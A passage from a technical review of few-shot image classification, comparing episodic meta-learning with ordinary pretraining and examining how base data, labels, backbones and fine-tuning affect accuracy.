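| Method | miniImageNet, 4 layers | miniImageNet, 18 layers | CUB, 4 layers | CUB, 18 layers | miniImageNet to CUB, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, linear head | 62.53% | 74.27% | 64.16% | 82.85% | 65.57% |
| Pretraining, cosine head | 66.43% | 75.68% | 79.34% | 83.58% | 62.04% |
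| MatchingNet | 63.48% | 68.88% | 75.29% | 84.45% | 53.07% |
| ProtoNet | 64.24% | 73.68% | 76.39% | 86.64% | 62.02% |
| MAML | 62.71% | 65.72% | 75.75% | 83.47% | 51.34% |
| RelationNet | 66.60% | 69.83% | 77.84% | 84.05% | 57.71% |

With a four-layer network, every episodic method beat the linear head on CUB by at least 11 points, but the cosine head beat all of them without episodes. Like ProtoNet's loss, the cosine head pulls the features of each class together during training. Most of the episodic methods' advantage with small networks therefore probably came from tighter class features, which other training methods can also produce.

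This also explains why deeper backbones narrow the gaps between methods on CUB. Chen and colleagues measured how spread out each class was relative to its distance from other classes, and this ratio fell as the backbone got deeper, for both base and novel classes. A deep network already produces fairly tight classes, so a loss designed to tighten them adds less. With five examples per class, the gap between the best and worst methods on CUB fell from 15.2 points with four layers to 4.7 with 34.

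On miniImageNet, the same gap grew from 4.1 to 10.3 points. Ordinary pretraining with a linear head gained 11 points from the added depth, while MAML, MatchingNet and RelationNet gained 3 to 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap grew because base and novel classes differ more in miniImageNet, whose classes are more varied than CUB's.

The last column shows results for a larger difference between base and novel classes, which tests this explanation. The linear head did best there. It learns new weights from the novel examples, whereas ProtoNet and MatchingNet apply a fixed rule and MAML takes only a few gradient steps. When Chen and colleagues trained a new linear head on MatchingNet's features and let MAML take 100 steps, both improved, especially on the birds. A new linear head could make ProtoNet worse when the base and novel classes were similar. The cosine head also did worse than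 the linear one in the last column, which fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that separating the base classes more strongly makes features less useful elsewhere.

Episodic methods may also do worse when the test tasks differ from the training episodes. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 5-way episodes and tested them on 20-way tasks from miniImageNet. With the 18-layer backbone and five examples per class, ProtoNet trailed the cosine head by 6 points, up from 2 on 5-way tasks, though it still beat the linear head.

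### Stronger baselines and a direct test

*Rethinking Few-shot Image Classification* strengthened the case for ordinary pretraining. Its linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-12 backbone scored 62.02% on miniImageNet with one example per class and 79.64% with five. MetaOptNet, an episodic method that fits a support vector machine in every episode, scored 62.64% and 78.63% with the same backbone. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark that keeps base and novel classes in separate broad categories, the simple method scored about 3 to 4 points higher than MetaOptNet. It averaged 68.02% across the ten datasets of Meta-Dataset, while the best earlier results for each dataset averaged 60.94%, though it scored lower on aircraft.

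An extra step called self-distillation added another 2 to 3 percentage points on miniImageNet. It trains a second copy of the network to match both the labels and the first network's predicted probabilities, which show, for example, that a goat looks more like a horse than like an airplane.

Ordinary training can replace episodes here because the tasks use separate classes, so they can all be merged into one large classification problem. That problem is harder than a 5-way episode because the network has to distinguish each image from 63 other base classes instead of four. Keeping the tasks apart, with a shared backbone and a separate head for each task, lowered one-shot accuracy from 62.02% to 58.53%. Snell and colleagues' success with 20-way episodes also fits the idea that harder classification during training helps.

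Results with a four-layer network depend a lot on the details of training. *Rethinking Few-shot Image Classification* reports 55.25% accuracy with one example per class, 13 points above Chen and colleagues' linear-head baseline. This difference between two versions of ordinary pretraining is larger than most differences between ordinary and episodic training.

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) report a more qualified success in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*. They pretrained a 28-layer wide ResNet and fine-tuned it on each support set. With one example per class on miniImageNet, this reached 57.73% accuracy, below MetaOptNet's 62.64%. Accuracy rose to 65.73% when they also fine-tuned on the unlabeled query images, using a penalty that pushes the predictions on them toward certainty. But MetaOptNet doesn't train on the query images, so the comparison isn't like for like.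 With five examples per class, using the query images barely improved accuracy. The method also took 20.8 seconds per episode, about 300 times as long as ProtoNet's 0.07.

The most direct test of matching training to the test is *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The study trained backbones in many ways, combined each one with many methods of adapting to the support set, from prototypes to full fine-tuning, and measured 5-way 5-shot accuracy on nine datasets. If matching mattered most, ProtoNet's features should do best with the prototype classifier, which they were trained for. The table gives accuracy with that classifier.

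| Backbone and base data | ProtoNet training | Ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, miniImageNet | 51.38% | 58.54% |
| ResNet-12, miniImageNet | 63.71% | 66.96% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.40% | 78.96% |

Ordinary pretraining scored higher at every size, and changing the adaptation method didn't change this order. With full fine-tuning of the ResNet-50, for example, ordinary pretraining scored 84.92% and practising on simulated tasks scored 78.42%. Luo and colleagues found the same across all their methods. A better way of training the backbone remained better, within the margin of error, whichever adaptation method followed it.

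Adding episodes (simulated few-shot tasks) after ordinary pretraining changed little. With a ResNet-12, Meta-Baseline, which adds them, scored 67.28%, compared with 66.96% for pretraining alone, a difference within the 0.4-point margin of error. The best episodic method with that backbone, FEAT, reached 69.06%, about the same as the best non-episodic one at 69.30%. However, all nine datasets differ from the base data, and Chen and colleagues also found episodes weakest in that situation.

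### Does MAML learn to adapt?

MAML's inner loop can update every layer. Raghu and colleagues tested whether it learns new features for each task or does little more than fit a new head to good features that the starting weights already produce. They trained a four-layer network with MAML and then froze layers at test time. On miniImageNet, freezing all the layers below the head lowered accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The inner loop also left the features nearly unchanged in every layer except the head.

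The head has to change between tasks, because the same output may stand for a dog in one task and an airplane in the next. Raghu and colleagues therefore tried a version of MAML called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the head in both training and testing. It scored 46.7% and 61.5%, and each training step was 1.7 times as fast. When they also discarded the trained head and classified each query by its similarity to the support features, the scores were 48.0% and 62.2%. On these benchmarks, MAML therefore works mainly by learning reusable features, as ordinary pretraining does.

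Their results do support episodes as a way of learning those features. With the same similarity rule, features from MAML scored 48.4% on one-shot tasks, features from ordinary training on all the base classes scored 39.7%, and features from an untrained network scored 32.9%. But their network was small, with 32 filters per layer. A linear head reached 55.25% on a wider four-layer network, which suggests that ordinary training can do much better than 39.7%.

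Reusing features may also limit MAML. *Meta-ticket (2022)* cites work on a variant called BOIL, which does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the backbone and leaving the head fixed. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test data came from a different dataset, where the original features are less likely to fit.

### Overfitting to the training tasks

Episodic training adds a second kind of overfitting, in which a network does well on new images from the training tasks but poorly on new tasks. MiniImageNet's 64 base classes allow about 7.6 million different 5-way combinations, but a network can still overfit to those classes because every episode draws from them. Chen and colleagues' five-shot ProtoNet reached its best accuracy on validation classes after 24,600 of its 40,000 training episodes.

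Ordinary pretraining has the same problem when there are too few base classes. On FC100, a benchmark with 60 base classes of small images, Dhillon and colleagues found that adding the 20 validation classes to the training data raised the one-shot accuracy of pretraining followed by fine-tuning from 38.25% to 43.80%. MetaOptNet gained about as much, from 41.1% to 47.2%. Luo and colleagues found that few-shot error falls as a power law in the number of base classes rather than in the number of images per class.

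A more extreme failure is specific to meta-learning. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call it the memorization problem. Suppose that in every training episode the first output always stands for kingfishers and the second for jays. A network can then learn an ordinary classifier for the base species and ignore the support set, with no increase in training loss. With new species, it has had no practice in using the support set. In Yin and colleagues' definition, memorization is complete when

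$$I(\hat{y};\,S \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

This means that the mutual information between the prediction *ŷ* and the support set *S* is zero once the query *x* and the weights θ are known, so swapping the support set for another would not change the prediction.

Standard benchmarks prevent this by shuffling which class each output stands for in every episode, so that no single classifier can solve all the tasks. When Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling, MAML's one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing and 41.1% for a nearest-neighbor baseline. On 20-way one-shot tasks with handwritten characters from Omniglot, its accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. ProtoNet avoids this failure because it can't make a prediction without computing prototypes from the support set.

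Shuffling isn't possible for every problem. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, a network had to predict how far an object in a picture had turned from its own reference position. Each object is a task, and the support set shows the object at known angles. With only 50 training objects, a network can memorize all 50 reference positions, which doesn't help it with a new object. In their medical example, each patient is a task, and a system that suggests medication could memorize the training patients and then ignore a new patient's medical history. Shuffling can't prevent this because which drug treats which symptom is fixed.

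Their remedy limits how much information the weights can store. It draws each weight that the inner loop doesn't adapt at random from a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network learns. The training loss includes a penalty, multiplied by a setting β, for how far these Gaussians are from a standard one. The penalty favors learning to read the 50 reference positions off the support set, because memorizing them requires storing more information in the weights. If β is too small, the network still memorizes, and if β is too large, it can't store enough to do the task at all.

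On the rotation task, the penalty cut MAML's average squared error on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26. On the unshuffled character tasks, it raised accuracy from 7.8% to 83.3%. For conditional neural processes, another meta-learning method, ordinary weight decay cut the error on the rotation task only from 8.48 to 6.86, while the new penalty cut it to 2.89.

### Where episodes still help

The rotation task is also the clearest case where episodic training beats ordinary pretraining. Yin and colleagues trained one network on all 50 objects together, then fine-tuned it on each new object's support set. Its error was 7.33, or 6.16 with weight decay, compared with 2.26 for MAML with their penalty. The same picture angle can have different correct answers for different objects, so the tasks don't merge into one ordinary problem as classification tasks with separate classes do. *Rethinking Few-shot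 Image Classification* concedes that methods such as MAML may still be preferable outside few-shot classification, for example in reinforcement learning.

In image classification, episodes help most when there is one example per class and the base classes closely resemble the new ones. On one-shot CUB tasks with an 18-layer backbone, Chen and colleagues measured 73.49% for MatchingNet and 72.99% for ProtoNet, compared with 65.51% for ordinary pretraining with a linear head and 67.02% with a cosine head. Episodic methods also did better when the base classes were Omniglot characters and the new ones were English letters and digits. With one example per class, RelationNet scored 75.55% and the linear head 63.94%, but with five examples the gap shrank from about 12 points to 3. Chen and colleagues think the baselines overfitted the base classes because they trained the Omniglot networks without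 augmentation, so a better-trained baseline might close part of the gap.

With five examples per class, a good episodic method can match ordinary pretraining on miniImageNet. In *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification*, Devos and Grossglauser (2019) represent each class by all the weighted combinations of its support features instead of their average, and assign a query to the class whose combinations come closest to it. Using Chen and colleagues' code and a ten-layer backbone, their method scored 76.29%, compared with 73.77% for ProtoNet. Ordinary pretraining with Chen and colleagues' cosine head had scored 75.90% with a backbone of the same depth.

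More recent work combines the two kinds of episodic method by fine-tuning a ProtoNet-style model on each new support set. The model's loss needs labeled query examples, but at test time only the support examples have labels. *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (Zhuang, Peeters and Richard, 2025) therefore splits the support set. With five classes of five examples each, one example from each class serves as a query while the other four form the support set, and each example takes a turn as the query. The model is trained with this same fine-tuning inside a variant of MAML, which is meant to keep it from overfitting the 25 examples.

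On 5-way 5-shot tasks with environmental sounds such as rain and barking dogs, this raised ProtoNet's accuracy from 82.34% to 85.97%. A cross-attention network, which learns which parts of the query and the prototype to compare, rose from 83.01% to 88.23%. The version of this network trained for fine-tuning scored only 81.67% before it was fine-tuned on the support set, so its gain came from adapting to each task. Raghu and colleagues did not find this kind of rapid learning in MAML. On spoken keywords, the cross-attention network gained 8 points, but ProtoNet gained less than 1.

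Their results also give some support to matching training to the test. Copying one support example, so that each practice task had five examples per class instead of four, raised ProtoNet's accuracy on environmental sounds further, to 87.08%. Accuracy was lower, at 84.43%, when the practice tasks grew from one example per class to four. But the method needs at least two examples per class, so it can't help with one-shot tasks, where episodes otherwise have their largest advantage in classification. Zhuang and colleagues compared it only with other episodic models, so it's unclear whether it would beat a well-trained ordinary backbone with a new head.

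## How much does the gain depend on the base data?

The gain from pretraining depends heavily on the base data, above all on how closely they resemble the target data. A larger collection of images helps most when it contains more images similar to the target images, and class labels on the base data matter most when the task has only one example per class. These effects are hard to separate because models pretrained on larger collections usually also have newer architectures and better training methods.

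### Base classes from the same domain

Standard benchmarks use different classes for pretraining and testing but take both from the same dataset. In the bird task, the base classes are a hundred other bird species, shown in the same kind of photograph. Someone who has only one photograph of each species of interest may not have thousands of labeled photographs of similar species either.

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured how much this arrangement helps. They used eight datasets: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, collections of Greek, Egyptian and Korean text, one of music notation and one of medical scans. For each target dataset, they trained MatchingNet, ProtoNet and RelationNet in three ways:

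- on the support set alone
- on other classes of the target dataset first (in-domain pretraining)
- on one of the other seven datasets first (out-of-domain pretraining)

The target classes never appeared in pretraining. Tasks had 5 or 20 classes with 1, 5 or 10 examples each.

On average, in-domain pretraining raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points over training on the support set alone, and out-of-domain pretraining raised it by 23.75. About 70% of the gain therefore required no images from the target's domain. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the other 9.66 points an optimistic bias in the usual benchmarks.

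The averages hide large differences between targets. On the five collections of characters, symbols and music notation, in-domain pretraining gained about 37 to 46 points. It gained only 13.43 on CIFAR-FS and 9.97 on miniImageNet. Pretraining on another domain instead lost 2.98 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.02 on miniImageNet, but about 12 points on average on the other six datasets. The choice of base data therefore matters most for specialized targets, which also gain the most from pretraining.

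To explain why using different classes is not enough to make a benchmark realistic, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues borrow a formula from domain adaptation, the study of models that move from one kind of data to another:

$$R_{\text{target}} \lesssim R_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{disc} + \lambda$$

Here *R*_source is the average loss on few-shot tasks from the base data, and *R*_target is the average loss on tasks from the target. The term disc measures how much the two sets of images differ in feature space, and λ is the error that would remain with the best rule for both. In-domain pretraining makes disc small, whether or not the classes overlap. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues use the formula only as a guide, since the original theory does not cover few-shot tasks with new classes.

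Fine-tuning the pretrained models on each support set made up for some of the mismatch. It raised accuracy by 7.69 points after out-of-domain pretraining but by only 1.37 after in-domain pretraining, which closed about 6 points of the gap. After out-of-domain pretraining, the gain was only 3.80 points with one example per class, compared with 10.15 with ten.

The study's broad pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the gap. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues resized every image to 40 × 40 pixels, used small networks and pretrained for only 4,000 episodes. With in-domain pretraining, accuracy on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks was 62.3%, whereas Snell and colleagues had reported 98.8% for ProtoNet in 2017. The small gain on miniImageNet probably also reflects weak networks, because recognizing objects in photographs takes more resolution and capacity than recognizing characters. The averages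 also depend on the analysis. An appendix gives a gain of 20.35 points, instead of 23.75, for out-of-domain pretraining without fine-tuning.

### Choosing the base data in advance

Accuracy also depends heavily on which of the seven sources is used for pretraining. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, accuracy after out-of-domain pretraining ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, with an average of 53.8%. Pretraining on Omniglot's own base classes gave 61.7%, about 11 points less than the best outside source. That source was probably a larger collection of characters. Omniglot has only 20 images of each character, while the Greek and Korean collections average about 1,500 and 900. If so, pretraining on a similar domain with many images per class can work better than pretraining on the target's own domain with few.

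Trying every source means pretraining a network on each one. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues instead predict which source will work best:

1. Compare each candidate source with the target using measures that require no pretraining on the source. They include differences in brightness and number of classes, the overlap between the two datasets in the feature space of DINOv2, and how well an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) trained on the support set can reconstruct the source's images.
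2. Combine these measures with factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related measures with a few underlying ones.
3. Keep the factor that best tracks the gains observed in earlier experiments.
4. Pick the source with the highest score on this factor.

The chosen factor had a correlation of 0.75 with the observed gains, compared with about 0.37 for the best single measure. The selected source gained a median of 1.37 points less than the best possible choice. But a much simpler rule, picking a source of the same general kind as the target (characters for characters, photographs for photographs), came within a median of 2.41 points of the best choice.

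The 1.37 figure may also be optimistic, because Galan-Cuenca and colleagues chose the factor using gains on the same eight datasets and describe no test on a held-out target. Someone with a new kind of image and no earlier experiments could reasonably start with the simple rule.

### Targets unlike photographs

Earlier tests that pretrained on miniImageNet and tested on CUB involved a fairly mild change, because CUB's bird images are still ordinary photographs of objects. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder benchmark, BSCD-FSL. Its base classes come from miniImageNet, and its four targets are diseased crop leaves, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays.

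The targets appear here in order of increasing distance from miniImageNet, as ranked in the survey *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition* (2023). *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) gives the reasons. Crop leaf images are color photographs of natural things, but very specialized ones. Satellite images are in color and show natural scenes, but have no perspective because the camera looks straight down. Chest X-rays have no perspective or color and don't show natural scenes.

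Guo and colleagues found that the accuracy of every method tended to fall as the images became less like natural photographs. Methods designed for cross-domain tasks lost the advantage they had shown on easier tests, and meta-learning sometimes did worse than a network with random weights. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) reports that the best method in Guo and colleagues' comparison was ordinary pretraining followed by a new linear classifier. When the base data are far from the target, more elaborate training on them can specialize the features in ways that don't help there.

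A change of domain does not always reduce accuracy much. *Meta-Album* (2023), a benchmark that covers many domains, reports that cross-domain accuracy was lower than within-domain accuracy, but not dramatically. The size of the drop depends on whether anything in the base data resembles the target. In baseline tests for the *NeurIPS'22 Cross-Domain MetaDL competition* (2022), the best method did well on one dataset when it trained on other classes from that dataset, but much worse when it trained on other domains. The organizers attribute the drop to this dataset looking like none of the others. They also found that starting from ImageNet weights worked considerably better than starting from random weights.

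Researchers now often skip the base classes. *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) uses the four BSCD-FSL targets but no miniImageNet images. It starts from public models pretrained on images and text, such as CLIP and its successors SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, and fine-tunes them on each support set. These tests are more realistic, but their results are not comparable with those from 2020. The target classes are also no longer guaranteed to be new to the network, because nobody has checked the hundreds of millions of web images used in pretraining for classes such as diseased leaves.

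### How much a larger collection helps

The most direct comparison of such models comes from FewTrans, a 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues. They fine-tuned all the weights of ten pretrained models on 600 tasks from each of ten target datasets. Each task has 2 to 15 classes, with at most ten examples per class. The table shows the average accuracy of seven of the models over all ten datasets, and their accuracy on four of them. ImageNet-1K is the standard set of 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images.

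| Model | Pretraining data | Average | Satellite images | Flowers | Fungi | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, labels | 68.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet-1K, labels | 77.9% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 60.8% | 55.7% |
| iBOT | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 78.0% | 89.1% | 93.6% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million images, labels | 79.5% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 67.9% | 57.5% |
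| CLIP-base | 400 million images with captions | 82.7% | 88.5% | 96.9% | 54.8% | 78.8% |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million images, no labels | 82.8% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million images, no labels | 85.3% | 87.7% | 99.9% | 74.9% | 70.3% |

The five modern models pretrained on ImageNet-1K averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, a difference within the margin of error, despite their different architectures and training methods. Models pretrained on more data did better. Luo and colleagues conclude that the size of the pretraining dataset matters, and that the choice of model matters far more than the fine-tuning method.

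The rows differ in more than size. ResNet-50 scored 9 points less than ConvNeXt-base with the same images and labels, because it is an older design and its training lacked most of the modern refinements. That gap is larger than the 7.3 points between the best ImageNet-1K model and DINOv2-base. The two DINOv2 models were trained on the same data and differ by 2.5 points. But DINOv2-small beat the best base-sized model trained on ImageNet-1K by almost 5 points, so a bigger network can't explain its lead.

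The number of images does not predict the ranking either. CLIP was pretrained on almost three times as many images as DINOv2 but scored 2.6 points lower than DINOv2-base. CLIP also had the advantage of using the class names, because its score in the table comes from fine-tuning both its image and text networks. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only the image network, CLIP averaged 81.0%.

The columns for single datasets suggest that larger collections help partly because they include more images similar to the new classes. On satellite images, the best model in the table is iBOT, which has the smallest collection, and the models with a hundred times as many images gained nothing. On flowers, accuracy rose from 90.8% with ConvNeXt to 99.6% with BiT, whose 14 million images come from the full ImageNet collection and include many kinds of plants. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images assembled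 by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing research datasets, so its lead may owe as much to the selection of images as to their number. A collection ten times as large helps the bird program if it contains more birds, but otherwise may do little.

### Newer backbones

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was trained on a collection about twelve times as large. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, along with CLIP-style models, using frozen features and a linear classifier, with four examples per class and all the classes of each dataset at once. Averaged over 12 datasets, DINOv3 scored 76.7%, DINOv2 60.7%, the original CLIP 67.1%, and DFN, a CLIP-style model trained on more carefully filtered data, 75.9%. On CUB, with all 200 bird species, DINOv3 scored 77.3%, DINOv2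 65.5%, CLIP 53.6% and DFN 66.9%.

DINOv2 trails CLIP in this comparison but leads it in FewTrans. The tests differ in their datasets, the number of classes and whether the backbone changes, so neither ranking holds in general. Satellite images were again an exception. The original DINO model, trained on ImageNet-1K without labels, scored 81.6% on them, ahead of DINOv3 at 77.2% and DINOv2 at 73.6%.

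With plenty of labels, the advantage of the newer model almost disappears. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for linear probes trained on the full training sets of 12 small datasets. The largest DINOv3 model averaged 93.0% and the largest DINOv2 model 92.6%, with 92.4% and 91.6% on CUB. The model sizes may not match those in the four-shot test, but the contrast fits the earlier leg-color example, in which a feature that the backbone had shrunk hardly helped with one photograph per species but still worked with many. Much of the progress in backbones may come from making useful features larger rather than adding new ones, and ordinary benchmarks with full training sets barely reflect this kind of progress.

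A newer, larger backbone is not always better. *SubspaceAD* (2026) describes a method that learns what a normal product looks like from a few images and then flags defects. The method worked better overall with DINOv2 than with the much larger DINOv3, especially at locating defects.

Backbones that perform equally well on familiar objects can differ on new ones. *WALDO* (2026) studies how to find a particular object in a cluttered scene from a single example image, using the same kind of head on several backbones. On objects absent from training, the success score ranged from 0.196 with SigLIP 2 to 0.446 with DINOv3. When the training objects included the 20 test objects, PE-Spatial and C-RADIOv4 scored 0.501 and 0.528, about the same as two DINOv3 runs at 0.534 and 0.510. On new objects, the score fell by 0.06 to 0.09 with DINOv3 but by about 0.28 with the other two, whose heads had overfitted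 far more to the training objects.

### Rare class names

CLIP's weakest results in FewTrans were on fungi and plant diseases. It scored 54.8% on fungi, lower than models trained on the far smaller ImageNet-1K, such as iBOT at 60.8%. On plant diseases it scored 77.2%, compared with 86.3% for iBOT and 91.8% for DINOv2-base.

Luo and colleagues trace this to the class names. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with each name, which works only if the names appeared often enough in its training captions. Many of the fungi have scientific names such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, and plant diseases have names made of common words in rare combinations, such as "cedar apple rust leaf". Without labeled examples, CLIP classified only 38.7% of the fungi and 46.0% of the plant diseases correctly, compared with 92.9% on CIFAR-100, whose classes are everyday things.

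Fine-tuning results support this explanation. On fungi, fine-tuning only the image network while still using the names gave 52.7%, and fine-tuning only the text network gave 62.5%. Ignoring the names and fully fine-tuning the image network with an ordinary classifier gave 58.9%. The misleading names were therefore worse than no names, and correcting them was better than correcting the image features.

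Luo and colleagues also compared how common each dataset's class names are with how much fine-tuning improved on CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and found a rank correlation of −0.881. Datasets with rarer names therefore tended to gain more from fine-tuning, as the explanation predicts. They describe their measure as one of rarity, but it uses Zipf scores, which are higher for more common words.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported *p*-value of 0.0039 fits a sample of eight datasets, but the benchmark has ten, so two are probably missing. Rare names also can't fully explain the gains. By the accuracies that Luo and colleagues report, fine-tuning both networks gained 24.1 points on satellite images but only 16.1 on fungi. Satellite images are unusual pictures, but their class names include ordinary words such as "forest" and "river". Luo and colleagues count aircraft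 names like "A340-600" as a difficulty, yet CLIP beat every other model on aircraft, perhaps because people who post photographs of aircraft often give the model number.

For the bird program, a model like CLIP is a good choice if its training captions often included the species' names. For an obscure species known mainly by its Latin name, an image-only model is probably safer.

### Training further on fewer base classes

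If closeness matters so much, some base classes may do more harm than good. Lafargue, Bendou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Few and Fewer* with a ResNet-12 pretrained on 712 ImageNet classes. They ran unlabeled images from the target domain through the network and kept the 50 base classes to which it gave the highest average probability. They then trained the network further on only those classes and used a prototype classifier on the few-shot task.

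The extra training raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points across eight target datasets and three kinds of task. On 5-way 1-shot tasks from CUB, accuracy rose 3.27 points, from 64.34% to 67.61%. In effect, the extra training discards features that distinguish trucks from teapots and strengthens those that distinguish birds. It can recover a feature like leg color if the first stage of training shrank it and it is needed to tell the bird classes apart.

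The method fails when the base data contain nothing relevant. For traffic signs, the most probable class was the nematode, a kind of worm, and accuracy fell by 0.79 to 1.82 points. For aircraft, ImageNet had only two useful classes, airliner and military plane, and one-shot accuracy rose by just 0.34 points. For CUB, by contrast, the network's predictions were spread over roughly 50 bird classes.

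Choosing the 50 classes from the support set alone worked slightly less well, with average gains of 1.31 to 1.43 points. The gap was largest on CUB, and Lafargue and colleagues attribute it to the noise of choosing from a few images. They also sorted the base classes into 11 groups, trained a specialized network on each group in advance, and used simple rules to pick one of these networks for each new task. For tasks with varying numbers of classes and examples, the best rule was to pick the network with the highest accuracy on the support set, which gained 1.13 points on average. Always picking the best network would have gained 2 to 6 points.

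These gains are real but small, and they were measured on a small backbone. The difference between pretrained models in FewTrans was several times as large. Lafargue and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea of a universal feature extractor. For now, though, switching to a better general-purpose backbone usually helps more than specializing a weak one. These experiments don't show how much specialization would add to a model such as DINOv3.

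### Do the base classes need labels?

Training with labels can cause a network to discard information needed to recognize new classes, as in the supervision collapse described earlier. Pretraining without labels avoids that risk, but the network must then learn useful features without information about which images belong to the same class.

Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller (2020) compared the two approaches in *Shot in the Dark*. For the label-free approach they used MoCo-v2, which trains a network to tell each image apart from every other, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In every case, they then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of the few examples. The table gives 5-way accuracy with a 101-layer ResNet.

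| Pretraining | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 | tieredImageNet, 1 | tieredImageNet, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes with labels | 62.7% | 77.6% | 70.5% | 83.8% |
| Base classes without labels | 57.5% | 77.2% | 68.0% | 84.3% |
| Features from both networks | 65.6% | 81.6% | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| Base and novel classes, all without labels | 80.4% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |

Removing the labels from the base data made almost no difference with five examples per class. With one example, it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on miniImageNet and 2.5 on tieredImageNet. Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller suggest that labels help a network learn higher-level concepts, which a classifier can use with very few examples. The gap closed as the number of examples grew, and with 100 per class on tieredImageNet, the label-free features were ahead by 1.3 points. Combining the two sets of features worked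 better than using either alone, so each network had learned something the other had not.

The last row shows the paper's main result, which beat methods that used the base labels. But it depends on unlabeled images of the novel classes, including the query images. A bird program would need many unlabeled photographs of the five species. When the extra unlabeled images came from classes outside the test, the advantage disappeared, and ordinary training with labels transferred better to new datasets. The result is therefore mainly evidence that closeness to the target matters, since no base data can be closer to the target than the target's own images.

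Pretraining without labels also needs a large network and plenty of images. With a modified ResNet-12 that many few-shot papers use, removing the labels lowered one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 61.7% to 47.8%. On Caltech-256, which has only about 30,000 images, it fell from 66.4% to 50.1% with a 101-layer network. Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller conclude that training with labels works better on small datasets.

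More recent results from small networks are more favorable to label-free pretraining. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treated every image in the source dataset as a separate class, much as Doersch and colleagues did in half of their training episodes. With out-of-domain pretraining and fine-tuning on the support set, this method gained 27.71 points over no pretraining, while pretraining with labels gained 27.97. Without fine-tuning, the gains were 19.78 and 20.35. Another method, which grouped the images into 1,000 clusters and used the clusters as classes, gained 24.98 points with fine-tuning and 16.51 without.

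Labels probably mattered so little here because the base data came from a different domain. Knowing which Greek letter an image shows is of limited use for telling organs apart. Earlier results on distant targets are consistent with this explanation. *Self-Supervision Can Be a Good Few-Shot Learner* (2022) reports that, on the BSCD-FSL targets, a ResNet-50 pretrained with the label-free method UniSiam on only miniImageNet's base classes clearly beat a ResNet-50 trained with labels on all of ImageNet. However, the labeled network's scores came from another group's paper, so differences in training may account for part of the margin.

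In FewTrans, labels made no measurable difference among modern models pretrained on ImageNet-1K. The two pretrained with labels averaged 77.6% and 77.9%, and the three pretrained without them averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%. The models had up to ten examples per class, and fine-tuning changed every weight, so these results are weak evidence about one-shot tasks with a frozen backbone, where labels helped most in the experiments of Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller. The main practical benefit of dropping the labels is access to more data. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images without class labels, and almost no one could label that many by hand.

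## Should the pretrained network be frozen or retrained on the few examples?

Retraining every weight of a pretrained network on a few images can avoid overfitting if the training steps are very small and training stops early enough. Under those conditions, full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods reach about the same accuracy. Freezing the whole backbone usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, and by more when the new images look unlike the pretraining images.

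### The case for changing few weights

For several years, many researchers who adapted CLIP to new tasks believed that full fine-tuning was bound to fail. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) collects some of their statements. Gao and colleagues, who proposed CLIP-Adapter, blamed the failure on the enormous number of weights and the shortage of examples. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced CoOp in 2022, wrote, "Obviously, fine-tuning the image encoder does not work well in low-shot regimes".

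Retraining the whole network on a few examples can overfit because it has far more weights than there are examples. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP has about 123 million weights in its transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most of the network, while a 5-way 1-shot task has five photographs. Parameter-efficient methods train far fewer weights. CoOp keeps the network frozen and learns a short series of vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name. CLIP-Adapter puts a small trainable module after the frozen network and mixes its output with the original features. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, LoRA with rank 2 trains only 3,072.

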